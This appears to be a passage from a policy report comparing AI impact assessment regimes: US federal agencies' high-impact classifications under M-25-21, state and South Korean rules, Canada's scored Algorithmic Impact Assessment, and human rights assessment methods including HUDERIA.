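Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place or stop using the system. The news site FedScoop then contacted 28 agencies and checked their public inventories of AI uses. The table gives some of the results from *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

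| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and reported no active use out of compliance |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with its independent review unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
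| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Had posted no updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the category can work at scale. Its 90 AI uses in the category include help with reading colonoscopies and breast exams, and it withdrew systems as well as completing forms. However, a completed field on a form does not show that the test behind it was good.

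The reclassifications may well have been right, even if they look suspicious. The Department of Energy's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot for office software and Copilot Studio, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A general office assistant is not normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and neither is a records system. An agency that had labelled too many uses as high-impact would need to make this kind of correction.

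Other cases are harder to defend. After the survey, Homeland Security posted an update that moved a few uses to "presumed high-impact but determined not". FedScoop found no justification for one of them, a mobile identity tool for travellers, although M-25-21 generally requires agencies to publish a summary of their reasons. At Health and Human Services, only two of nearly 450 listed uses were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*, and the department had demoted several others. Veterans Affairs' large hospital system explains part of the contrast between the two departments, but two is a strikingly low number for a health department.

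The clearest dispute involves the Small Business Administration, which had identified no high-impact uses. Its inventory omitted a pilot it was running with the data company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general concluded that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact. Managers had told the inspector general that it didn't, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports. The inspector general seems to have the better argument, because fraud detection is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The agency agreed to improve how it identifies such uses.

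Waivers have been rare. FedScoop describes only one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. Waivers are likely rare because reclassifying a system is easier. Reclassification exempts the system from all seven practices at once, while a waiver lifts only the requirements it names and must be certified again every year.

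### When a human reads the file

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, addressed a summarising tool almost identical to the one described above. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, by OPM's director (Kupor, 2026), advised agencies that software which summarises applicants' documents is generally not high-impact if an official reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. The same reasoning can exempt software that scores and ranks candidates, as long as the official can trace each score to the agreed criteria and the applicant's answers.

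Kupor calls this test "functional, not formal". If officials in practice approve the output without checking the record, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure. The guidance is OPM's view, and each agency still decides for itself.

OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argued that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions. But in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he objects that a tool can summarise a candidate, recommend a decision and greatly affect the outcome, yet still be exempt from the minimum practices.

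The exemption also depends on an official properly reviewing every application, although the tool is bought to save reading time. Suppose a job attracts 400 applications and each takes ten minutes to read, or about 67 hours in all. Reading two-minute summaries instead would take about 13 hours. Properly reviewing every application as well would use up most or all of the time saved, so an official who still saves that much time has probably stopped doing the review. Linking each statement in the summary to its place in the file, as OPM recommends, might still save some time. But an official who checks only those statements could miss something the summary leaves out, such as the reason for a career gap.

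Staff cuts make this worse. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. Rojas was talking about AI tools in general, and wanted tight limits on what they could do unsupervised. His remark is not evidence that hiring officials skip files, but an agency that claims the exemption should be able to show that its officials have time to read them.

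### Colorado, California and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 AI act, since repealed, covered systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions in fields such as employment, education, health care and housing. A factor was substantial if it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. A summarising tool would probably have met that test, unless its deployer could classify it as performing a narrow procedural task. Deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification.

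The state postponed the act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act covers systems that "materially influence" a decision and requires no impact assessments. On an ordinary reading, its trigger is also narrower than the old act's, because an output that could alter a decision does not always influence it. Before launch, a deployer can also judge more easily whether an output could alter a decision than whether it will influence one.

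Businesses had objected to the cost of the 2024 act, and Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations about its complexity. Opponents said the paperwork would burden small firms most, although the act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the assessments. Consumer and labour groups defended the act, arguing that rejected applicants rarely learn that software played a part and so cannot complain about it. That is a good argument for requiring an assessment before a system is used. Because the requirement never took effect, nobody knows how much the assessments would have cost or what problems they would have found.

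California requires businesses large enough to fall under its privacy law to assess the risks before using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, in areas including jobs, education and health care. The state's privacy agency issued the rules, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. The technology counts only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool that summarises information for a manager would not require an assessment on this ground if the manager understands the summary, weighs it with other relevant information and has the authority to decide otherwise.

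But California also requires an assessment for other activities, such as selling personal data or, with some exceptions, processing sensitive data like health information. The summarising tool could therefore need one if the applications contain sensitive data. A rule based on data targets harm less precisely, but a company can't avoid it by claiming careful review by a manager.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including health care, hiring and the evaluation of school pupils. Companies must check in advance whether their system qualifies, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm. They need only make an effort to assess the system's effects on people's rights.

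Congress could pass a law that overrides state AI rules, which is known as federal preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's act by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's rules and Colorado's new act stand unless Congress preempts them or a court strikes them down.

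### The incentive to classify out

Almost all of these rules let the organisation that would pay for an assessment make the initial decision about whether one is required. If an assessment costs $50,000 and a decision to skip it has a 2% chance of being examined and overturned, skipping is cheaper on average unless the penalty exceeds $2.5 million ($50,000 ÷ 0.02). The EU can fine providers that misclassify a system to avoid its requirements. M-25-21 has no fines, and its main sanction is having to stop using a non-compliant system, which makes it more attractive to reclassify a system to avoid the assessment.

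Reputation and professional pride also give agencies reasons to classify systems as high-impact, and Veterans Affairs kept 90 uses in that category. Classifying every system as high-impact would not help, because reviewing office assistants leaves less time for software that reads scans, and people learn to fill in forms without thinking. The number of exempted systems is therefore a poor measure of evasion. It is more useful to know whether anyone outside the project has checked the reasons for the exemptions.

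Publishing the grounds for each exemption would help and takes little effort once someone has written them down, so the EU's shorter database entry is a step backwards. Independent checks also work, as the dispute over the loan-fraud pilot showed, though the watchdog had to find a system that was missing from the inventory. Canada's sliding scale weakens the incentive to score a system too low, because a lower score reduces the work but doesn't eliminate it.

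Employers can also test claims about human review. During a pilot, an employer could give the same 200 applications to three managers, two without summaries and one with them. If the first two disagree with each other on 10 applications, but the third disagrees with each of them on about 40, the summaries are probably changing decisions. In a fair test, the managers would take turns using the summaries, since the third might simply be stricter. The test would take extra hours, though far fewer than a full assessment, and an employer that finds no difference would have evidence for an exemption.

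## Algorithmic impact assessment and Canada's scoring system

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is an impact assessment of an automated decision system, usually a questionnaire filled in by the organisation planning to use the system. The term spread after April 2018, when Reisman, Schultz and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a proposal for public agencies. A year later Canada's federal government made an AIA compulsory for its own departments. The government publishes the questionnaire, the scoring rules and completed assessments, so outsiders can examine its method in unusual detail.

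### What AI Now proposed and what Canada kept

Reisman and colleagues objected that public agencies were buying systems before outsiders could question them. Under their proposal, an agency would announce each system before acquiring it and publish its own assessment of the likely harm. Independent researchers would get access to study the system over time, and the public could comment. People could also challenge an inadequate assessment, or a harmful use that the agency had failed to correct.

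| AI Now proposal | What Canada did |
|---|---|
| The agency assesses its own system | Kept it |
| The public hears of the system before the agency acquires it | Kept part of it: departments publish the assessment before launch, which may be long after the purchase |
| Outside researchers get continuing access | Substituted a review by one or two experts, except for the lowest-impact systems |
| The public comments and the agency responds | Left it optional, though consultation earns points |
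| People can challenge a poor assessment | Dropped it, but people can use existing appeals against a decision in their own case |

Canada's rules include the parts of AI Now's proposal that a department can carry out alone, but omit most of those that gave outsiders a say. A department that licenses proprietary software must retain the government's right to test it, and can bring in outside reviewers for an audit, investigation or court case. University researchers have no right to the same access. The overlap with AI Now's proposal may be partly coincidence, since the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the first drafting of the rules to October 2017, six months before the proposal appeared.

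One practical reason to leave out public comment is that the federal government lists more than 400 AI systems, and few people would read that many technical notices. The right to challenge an assessment is more important. Someone who loses a benefit can appeal, but each appeal covers a single decision and comes after the harm, and the official who corrects that decision need not examine the model behind it.

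### From answers to a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the rules for technology that assists or replaces human judgement in federal decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as decisions about benefits, visas and federal jobs. It does not cover private employers, or most hospitals and schools, which are a provincial responsibility.

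The definition probably includes a tool that only summarises applications. Canada's immigration department has used one called Chinook to condense visa files for its officers since 2018. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports the department's position that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, makes no decisions and is not AI. That doesn't settle whether Chinook needs an assessment, because the directive covers any technology that assists a decision.

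A department completes the questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before launch, and it publishes the second version. The 65 risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points, and the 41 questions about safeguards produce a mitigation score of up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026.

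The table gives the maximum score for each risk area and invented scores for a system that ranks applicants for federal jobs. The sample topics come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Risk area | Sample topic | Questions | Maximum | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits | 10 | 22 | 12 |
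| System | Who developed it, and whether staff could manage without it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it is secret or hard to explain | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The field, such as immigration or employment | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | How serious, lasting and reversible the effects are | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | Use of personal information, and who collected it | 16 | 55 | 33 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 98 |

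The tool then turns the score into a level:

1. The raw score is 98 out of 169, or 58.0%.
2. If the department has at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77, the raw score falls by 15%. That leaves 83.3 points (98 × 0.85), or 49.3% of the maximum.
3. Scores up to 25% are level I, 26% to 50% level II, 51% to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV.

With 62 mitigation points the ranking tool is therefore at level II, and with 61 it is at level III.

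An assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the federal payroll, confirms that the deduction is 15% of the score, not 15 percentage points. The department gave an AI assistant for its backlog of pay cases a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 37 and a final score of 46 (54 × 0.85 = 45.9). It seems to have used an earlier version of the questionnaire, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set maximums of 126 points for the raw score and 46 for mitigation. On those figures, the assistant only just qualified for the deduction, with 80.4% of the mitigation points, and would have been at level II even without it.

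The credit matters more near a threshold. It moves any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58.8% from level III to level II, and any system between 76% and about 88.2%, roughly half of the level IV range, down to level III.

### What the level changes

The main duties at each level, in the directive's 2023 text, are these:

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
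| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a published description of the system | Same as level III |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
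| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head, its most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Explanations also become more specific to the individual as the impact level rises. At the lowest level, a department publishes a general account of how the system contributes to common results. At higher levels, it must explain each refusal to the person concerned. At every level, the department must publish the assessment, test for bias, monitor outcomes and tell people about any way to challenge a decision.

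The government amended the directive in June 2025, so departments should check the exact wording, but the basic structure remains. According to the Secretariat's 2026 guidance, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the impact level.

The 2023 text of the directive still requires peer review and a basic notice when the ranking tool drops from level III to level II. It no longer requires a person to make the final decision, the deputy head to approve the system, staff to take courses or the department to publish a description of how the system works. A department can keep all of these voluntarily, and other hiring rules may require some of them, but automated systems often save the most money by removing the human decision.

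### Should good process offset severity?

A reasonable argument for the credit is that good data and a working appeals process reduce harm, so a careful project may need less supervision than a careless one with the same raw score. The prospect of a lower level also gives teams a reason to build safeguards early, when changes are easier to make. The credit is also modest, since it can lower a system by at most one level and has no effect on the level of a system that scores above 88.2%.

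Safeguards mostly make harm less likely or easier to correct, but the loss is just as serious for anyone who still suffers it. The credit for one safeguard can also cancel its benefit if it leads the department to drop another. Suppose a system would wrongly refuse 200 of 10,000 applicants, and better data cuts that to 100. If the better data earns the credit and the department then removes a human decision that would have caught half the errors, 100 people are still wrongly refused, the same number as with the old data and the human decision. Keeping both safeguards would have cut the number to 50.

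A department can also earn points for things it has to do anyway, since the mitigation questions cover data quality, privacy and appeals, which all have separate federal requirements. Consultation, which is closer to what AI Now wanted, is worth only 10 of the 77 points. A department with no consultation points could still score 67, or 87%, and get the full credit.

It would be better to set the level from the raw score alone and show the mitigation score beside it. The official who approves the system could then see how serious the effects might be and how much had been done about them. Human rights impact assessment similarly ranks harms by severity and does not lower the ranking because the process was good.

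The raw score can understate severity even before the credit is applied. The data section carries more points than the impact section. A system with the maximum score in both the impact and decision sections would get 60 points from them, or 35.5% of the total, which is only enough for level II. Real systems with grave effects usually score points in other sections too, because they use personal data and are hard to explain. But the 20 impact questions are worth an average of 2.6 points each, so one catastrophic effect can add less to the score than several minor technical drawbacks.

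Another weakness is that the instructions require assessors to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This makes sense for questions about safeguards, since an unknown safeguard shouldn't earn credit. But on questions about risk, a department that knows little about a vendor's product can get a lower score than one that investigated and found problems. A few questions, including one about bias in the training data, have an "unsure" option, which might reduce the problem if it carries points.

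Johnson and Heidari note that the tool calculates the score in real time as the assessor answers. A team two points above a threshold can therefore see which answer would bring its score below it. Honest teams may find that feedback useful, but it leaves publication and peer review as the main protection against answers chosen to lower the score, and level I systems have no peer review.

### The amendments of 2023 and 2025

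The most important change in 2023 was probably to the timing of publication. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) required departments to complete an assessment before launch but did not require them to publish it by then. The 2023 version requires both, so outsiders can object before people depend on the system, as they can with environmental assessments.

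The 2023 amendments also widened the directive's scope and strengthened its rules on explanation, bias testing, data governance and peer review. The questionnaire gained questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities. Departments must now state whether they considered a process without automation. The earlier test results on AI systems suggest that this comparison is worthwhile.

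The next review began in 2024. Its first goal, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), was to "increase and verify" compliance by departments. The review proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system met the rules. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would also have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use those records to correct it.

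The government adopted its amendments on 24 June 2025. Its summary of them lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. Under the current guidance, departments must approve, review and update their assessments. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations.

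The 2024 review also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, such as taking police action against people solely because of a predicted crime score, or inferring people's emotions to judge their skills without human oversight. The list addressed a gap in the scoring system, which adds safeguards as risk rises but does not prohibit a system at any score. Ministers can refuse to approve a level IV system, but the directive does not require approval to operate a system at level I or II.

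The revised questionnaire has 65 risk questions, up from 51. Useful additions include a question about how badly the system could affect people it wrongly includes or overlooks, which would have been worth asking about newcomers with thin records in Allegheny County. Another is whether any variable could be a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race. Consultation went from 2 points to 10. But the impact and decision sections together fell from 38.9% of the available risk points to 35.5%, mainly because the section on the system itself grew from 0 to 17 points.

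### The public record

Departments publish their assessments on the Open Government Portal, including one on visa triage, released in January 2022 and updated in January 2025, and others on work permits, passports and disability benefits for veterans. Comparing them takes care because the point totals have changed. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that manages benefit claims show 30 points and level I, while those for another, which puts first the claims whose recalculation is most likely to change a payment, show only 27 points but level II. The departments probably used different versions of the questionnaire, so it is better to compare levels or percentages than raw points.

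In November 2025 the government published a wider register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. The study counted features such as the intended users and the vendor, then coded what the descriptions included about human discretion, administrative procedure and the algorithm itself. It found that 86% of the systems were for internal use to improve efficiency. The entries described technical functions but regularly left out the judgement and training staff needed, and how staff dealt with uncertain results. The paper argues that this presents AI as a reliable tool and leaves out the possibility that someone might want to contest a decision.

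Tools used only by civil servants, which make up the 86%, can still affect the public, as visa triage does. The remaining 14%, about 57 systems, is therefore not the number that need an assessment. Dividing the number of published assessments by 409 wouldn't give a compliance rate either, because the directive doesn't cover systems that play no part in decisions about people.

The researchers read the register but did not observe any system in use, so staff may have had training that the register does not describe. One researcher did the initial coding, and the team settled disagreements by discussion without calculating how often independent coders would agree. The government calls the register an early version and assembled it from existing material, including AIAs, parliamentary answers and information requests, so some of the gaps may come from those sources. Whatever their cause, the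 gaps can leave a reader unable to tell whether anyone checks a system's output.

### Waiting for a visa

The other 2026 study compares an assessment with what applicants report. Canada's immigration department sorts visitor visa applications from abroad by risk, and the result influences how it handles each one. Das, Ahmed and colleagues read the department's AIA and a peer review of it by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. They also analysed discussions among applicants on Reddit, using counts and close reading.

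They describe three mismatches between the official documents and applicants' experience. The documents emphasise transparency, but applicants could not tell how officers reached decisions and tried to work out the criteria by comparing cases. The documents present a uniform procedure, but applicants' experience depended on their nationality and circumstances. Applicants also experienced waiting as a harm in itself, because it left them and their families unable to plan, and the assessment did not adequately capture this harm.

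Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and people with smooth applications have less reason to post. Applicants also usually can't tell whether a delay comes from the triage model, an officer or a shortage of staff. The study therefore can't establish how much harm the model causes. It is stronger evidence about what the assessment leaves out, because showing an omission only requires finding a plausible concern that the document doesn't address.

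The questionnaire helps explain the omission about waiting. Its 2025 wording lets a department give a backlog as its reason for automating, and say that service would be slower without the system. The impact section has scales for how long the effects of a decision last and how reversible they are, but none for the effects of waiting for the decision. Faster average processing can therefore count in the system's favour even if the people it ranks as risky wait longer. A department that thought of this problem could mention it in a text box.

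### Who decides what counts as an impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) give a general explanation for omissions like this one. They distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, the measures assessors use to stand for those harms. An environmental assessor, for example, might measure decibels in place of disturbed sleep. An organisation that assesses itself will tend to measure things it can easily count and influence, so it may reduce the measured impact while leaving the harm largely unchanged. Metcalf and colleagues want the people at risk, along with outside experts and advocates, to help decide what the assessment measures.

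One reply is that every assessment has to select what to measure. A fixed list of questions makes departments answer some they might prefer to avoid, and it lets others compare systems. If each department designed its own measures with community groups it chose, systems would be much harder to compare, and a department could pick agreeable groups. Consultation is also difficult when the people affected live abroad, apply once and have no organisation to represent them.

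The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that the team in charge of Canada's AIA calls it a work in progress, and the government has revised it repeatedly. The 2025 version has more room for written explanations and a question about which groups would suffer the most serious negative effects.

These replies justify a standard questionnaire but not leaving affected people out of its revision. The government consulted more than 30 groups for the 2023 changes, including civil society organisations and networks for groups that face discrimination. Consulting on the questionnaire takes less work than consulting separately on every system to find missing harms. A visa applicants' group could propose a question about waiting, and once added, it would appear in every later assessment. Departments would then need to consult mainly about whatever is unusual in their own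 system.

### What an organisation gains from a low score

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) examines how organisations apply such rules. In Selbst's account, assessment should make developers consider harm early and reduce it, and should also create records that policymakers can learn from. Regulators depend on developers for both aims because only the developers know the system well. Private companies also want to make money and avoid liability, and a candid description of a likely harm might later help someone sue. Selbst therefore expects companies to interpret the rules in ways that disrupt their projects as little as possible.

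Selbst therefore thinks the first aim will be hard to achieve in the short term. He is more hopeful about the second, because records can be useful even when companies comply imperfectly. Over time, he argues, engineers could also come to see documentation as part of good work, and then it would need less enforcement.

His argument is about companies, and Canadian departments do not have a profit motive. But they do have backlogs and budgets, and a lower level saves them reviews and approvals. Without a clear standard, it is easier for departments to assess themselves generously. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, said in parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca that departments had looked for the bar they needed to meet, but nobody had developed one. The 2024 plan to verify compliance suggests that the Secretariat did not consider self-assessment enough either.

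Public bodies also have incentives to be careful. Ministers must answer for scandals, courts can overturn unfair decisions, and many officials want to treat people properly. A senior official who must sign an assessment has a personal reason to read it. Peer review can also help. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), available to departments since January 2025, defines the process and the roles. But the department selects the reviewer from the permitted categories, which include contractors, and a contractor who wants more work has some reason to be lenient.

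There is more evidence that Canada's assessments serve Selbst's second aim than his first. Researchers could compare the visa assessment with applicants' accounts only because the department had published it, and they found a specific omission that the Secretariat can correct. There is much less evidence that assessments have changed systems before launch. Departments could provide it by publishing their design-stage answers alongside the final ones. If the score fell, readers could see whether the department had changed the system or only its answers.

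## Human rights impact assessment

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) measures a project's effects against internationally recognised rights and ranks the harms by their severity to the people affected. Its main source is the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the United Nations adopted in 2011. They cover core labour standards and every right in the International Bill of Human Rights, including the rights to privacy, health, education, work and social security. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, which starts from the features of a project, an HRIA therefore starts from a fixed list of rights.

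The principles are a standard of conduct, not a treaty. Human rights treaties bind states and generally leave the regulation of companies to national law. A public hospital or benefits agency is part of the state, so it has legal obligations that a private employer using the same software may not have.

### From finding a harm to reporting on it

Principles 17 to 21 describe human rights due diligence, a continuing process of which the impact assessment is one part. An employer planning to buy software that ranks job applicants would go through four steps:

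1. **Assess.** The employer works out who could be harmed and how, with help from human rights experts and in consultation with the people affected. The aim is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people".
2. **Act.** It gives someone the responsibility, budget and authority to prevent the harms.
3. **Track.** It checks whether the measures work, using feedback from applicants as well as its own figures.
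4. **Communicate.** It gives outsiders enough information to judge its response, and reports formally if severe harm is possible.

The process should begin as early as possible, because contract terms can already raise or lower the risk. An employer that signs a contract before assessing the software may have no right to test it.

A company's duties depend on how it is involved in a harm. *Phase 3*, the Danish Institute for Human Rights' guidance on analysing the impacts of digital products (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020), gives two hiring examples. A property company whose ranking software recommends only men from the ethnic majority has caused discrimination, even though it bought the software. A developer that knew such results were possible and didn't warn its customers has contributed to the discrimination. If a company is linked to a harm only through a business partner, it should use any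 influence it has over the partner to address the harm. If it has no influence and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship.

### Severity before likelihood

Severity has three parts. Scale is how serious the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is the extent to which they cannot be restored to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. Kernell and Veiberg suggest grading each part from A, the most severe, to C.

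| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 20% of the local population, or over 50% of an identifiable group | Over 10% of the population, or 10–50% of a group | Over 5% of the population, or under 10% of a group |
| Scale | Possible death, or lasting damage to health or quality of life | Loss of necessities such as education or a livelihood | Anything else |
| Irremediability | Difficult or impossible to put right | Possible but not easy | Easy |

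Ordinary risk management multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. In a 2012 guide to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the United Nations human rights office calls severity "the predominant factor" and gives probability a smaller role, helping to decide which potential harms to tackle first. Kernell and Veiberg consider probability only when a company faces several severe harms and cannot deal with them all at once.

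Multiplying a harm's probability by its severity can rank a nuisance above a disaster. A 50% chance of a harm rated 2 scores 1, while a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm rated 500 scores 0.5. The company can apologise for the nuisance and correct it later, but it may be unable to correct the disaster. Probabilities for a new product are also largely guesswork, usually by people who want to launch it.

Still, a team that ignored probability could spend its whole budget on far-fetched disasters. Kernell and Veiberg's compromise is sensible because it uses the least reliable numbers last. They also replace a percentage with questions a team can investigate, such as whether users have a motive to misuse the product and whether local law makes misuse more likely.

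### One benefits system, scored twice

Suppose a benefits agency handles claims from 100,000 people a year. A new system would pay 99,000 of them 20 days sooner and wrongly cut off the other 1,000. An analyst values the faster payment at $100 per person and a wrongful cut-off, which takes months to reverse, at $4,000.

| | Sum of costs and benefits | Severity of harm to rights |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 faster payments | +$9.9 million | Recorded separately |
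| 1,000 wrongful cut-offs | −$4 million | Loss of livelihood, hard to undo for anyone evicted |
| Result | +$5.9 million | A severe harm that needs prevention |
| Conclusion | Launch | Change the design before launch |

The result depends on the value the analyst assigns to a cut-off, and claimants had no part in setting that value. The sum is positive if the value is below $9,900, but at $20,000 the system would show a loss of $10.1 million.

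On Kernell and Veiberg's grades, cutting off 1% of claimants is only a C for scope. If 600 of those 1,000 claimants belong to a group of 1,500 people with irregular earnings, 40% of that group is affected and the grade rises to B. Scale is also a B, or an A for someone who can no longer afford medicine. Irremediability might be a C for a claimant with savings who soon gets back pay, and an A for one who has lost a home, because money counts as a remedy only as far as it can restore a person's earlier situation. If the system also sent 60,000 claimants a confusing letter, that would be an A for scope but a C for scale and irremediability. The assessor would prioritise the cut-offs, although the letters reached 60 times as many people.

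The 99,000 faster payments do not lower any of these grades, because the people who gain are not the people who lose their income. The UN office writes that there is no human rights equivalent of a carbon offset. Kernell and Veiberg apply this to benefits from the same product that causes the harm. Their example is a surveillance company that claims a net benefit from reducing violent crime, while its technology leads to more wrongful arrests of people from ethnic minorities. They want benefits considered separately from harms, because readers who see the two together may subtract one from the other. Canada's credit for good safeguards raises a similar problem.

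In the benefits case, a better design would let the system approve claims but not stop payments. If the system proposes 3,000 cut-offs and a staff member spends half an hour reviewing each, the reviews take 1,500 hours and cost $75,000 at $50 an hour. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 200 people still lose their payments wrongly, and the agency could keep paying anyone who appeals. Even without that last safeguard, the net benefit rises to about $9 million. A careful analyst would therefore choose this design too, but only if somebody proposed it, and nobody has a reason to look for a better design when the first result is positive.

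Refusing to offset harms has limits as a guide to decisions. If the agency's current staff wrongly cut off 2,000 people a year, rejecting the system because of its 1,000 errors would leave more people without income. Adopting the system would reduce that harm rather than compensate for it with an unrelated benefit, although some of the 1,000 would be people whom the old process had treated correctly. Slow payment can also violate rights if claimants go hungry while they wait. An assessor should therefore grade the harms of the existing process in the same way as those of the system.

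### HUDERIA stage by stage

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has adapted these ideas to AI in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). This voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. It has four elements and a repeated review, applied here to the benefits system.

| Stage | What the team does | Benefits system |
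|---|---|---|
| Context-based risk analysis (COBRA) | Describes the system, lists risk factors, maps possible harms and decides whether to continue | Learns that staff would stop payments on the system's advice |
| Stakeholder engagement | Identifies affected groups, considers its own blind spots and consults people | Asks claimants what happens in their first week without money |
| Risk and impact assessment | Works out how each harm could occur, then rates its scale, scope, reversibility and probability | Follows an outdated wage record through to a missed rent payment |
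| Mitigation plan | Chooses safeguards and remedies, and assigns responsibility for them | Requires staff to confirm each cut-off |
| Iterative review | Repeats the work when the system or its setting changes | Reassesses after a change in benefit rules |

COBRA sorts risk factors into those that come from the system's purpose and setting, from its design, and from the way an organisation uses it. It ends with a triage, in which the team can stop if the risks are negligible or the system should not go ahead. The Council of Europe suggests several "zero questions" for this decision, including whether an existing process would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks.

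The engagement stage includes a "positionality reflection", in which team members consider how their own background affects what they notice. People with steady salaries, for example, could easily overlook how a system treats irregular earnings. During the assessment, the team also considers each group's exposure, meaning the share of its members who are harmed. The Council of Europe gives the example of people of low socio-economic status, who may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits.

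Mitigation measures should, in order of preference, avoid a harm, reduce it, restore the person's situation or, only if nothing else works, compensate them. Letting the benefits system approve claims but never stop payments would avoid most of the danger. A helpline would reduce it, and back pay would restore the situation of some claimants, but not of those already evicted.

HUDERIA differs from the Danish guidance in two ways. It makes probability a standard factor alongside severity when a team sets priorities, and it has the team consider during triage whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. Weighing benefits against risks could repeat the calculation used to approve the 1,000 cut-offs. But in triage the team also considers whether the use is incompatible with respect for human rights. It should decide this separately, because a large benefit does not make an incompatible use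 acceptable.

HUDERIA allows teams to change the order of the stages, use only some of them, skip stakeholder engagement and choose how to combine the ratings. The Council of Europe states that the supporting materials are neither best practice nor minimum standards. This flexibility makes HUDERIA easier to fit into existing procedures, but it also means an organisation can truthfully claim to have used it after very little work. A buyer who receives a vendor's HUDERIA report should check which stages the vendor completed and whom it consulted.

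### The treaty and its status

HUDERIA accompanies the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must have measures to manage AI's risks and impacts, but they do not have to use HUDERIA, and the Council of Europe does not treat it as a guide to interpreting the treaty.

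The Convention takes effect just over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three because the EU is not a member state. Albania's signature on 15 June brought the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe, but a signature alone does not bind a country to the treaty's duties. After Albania signed, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed no date of entry into force for the EU.

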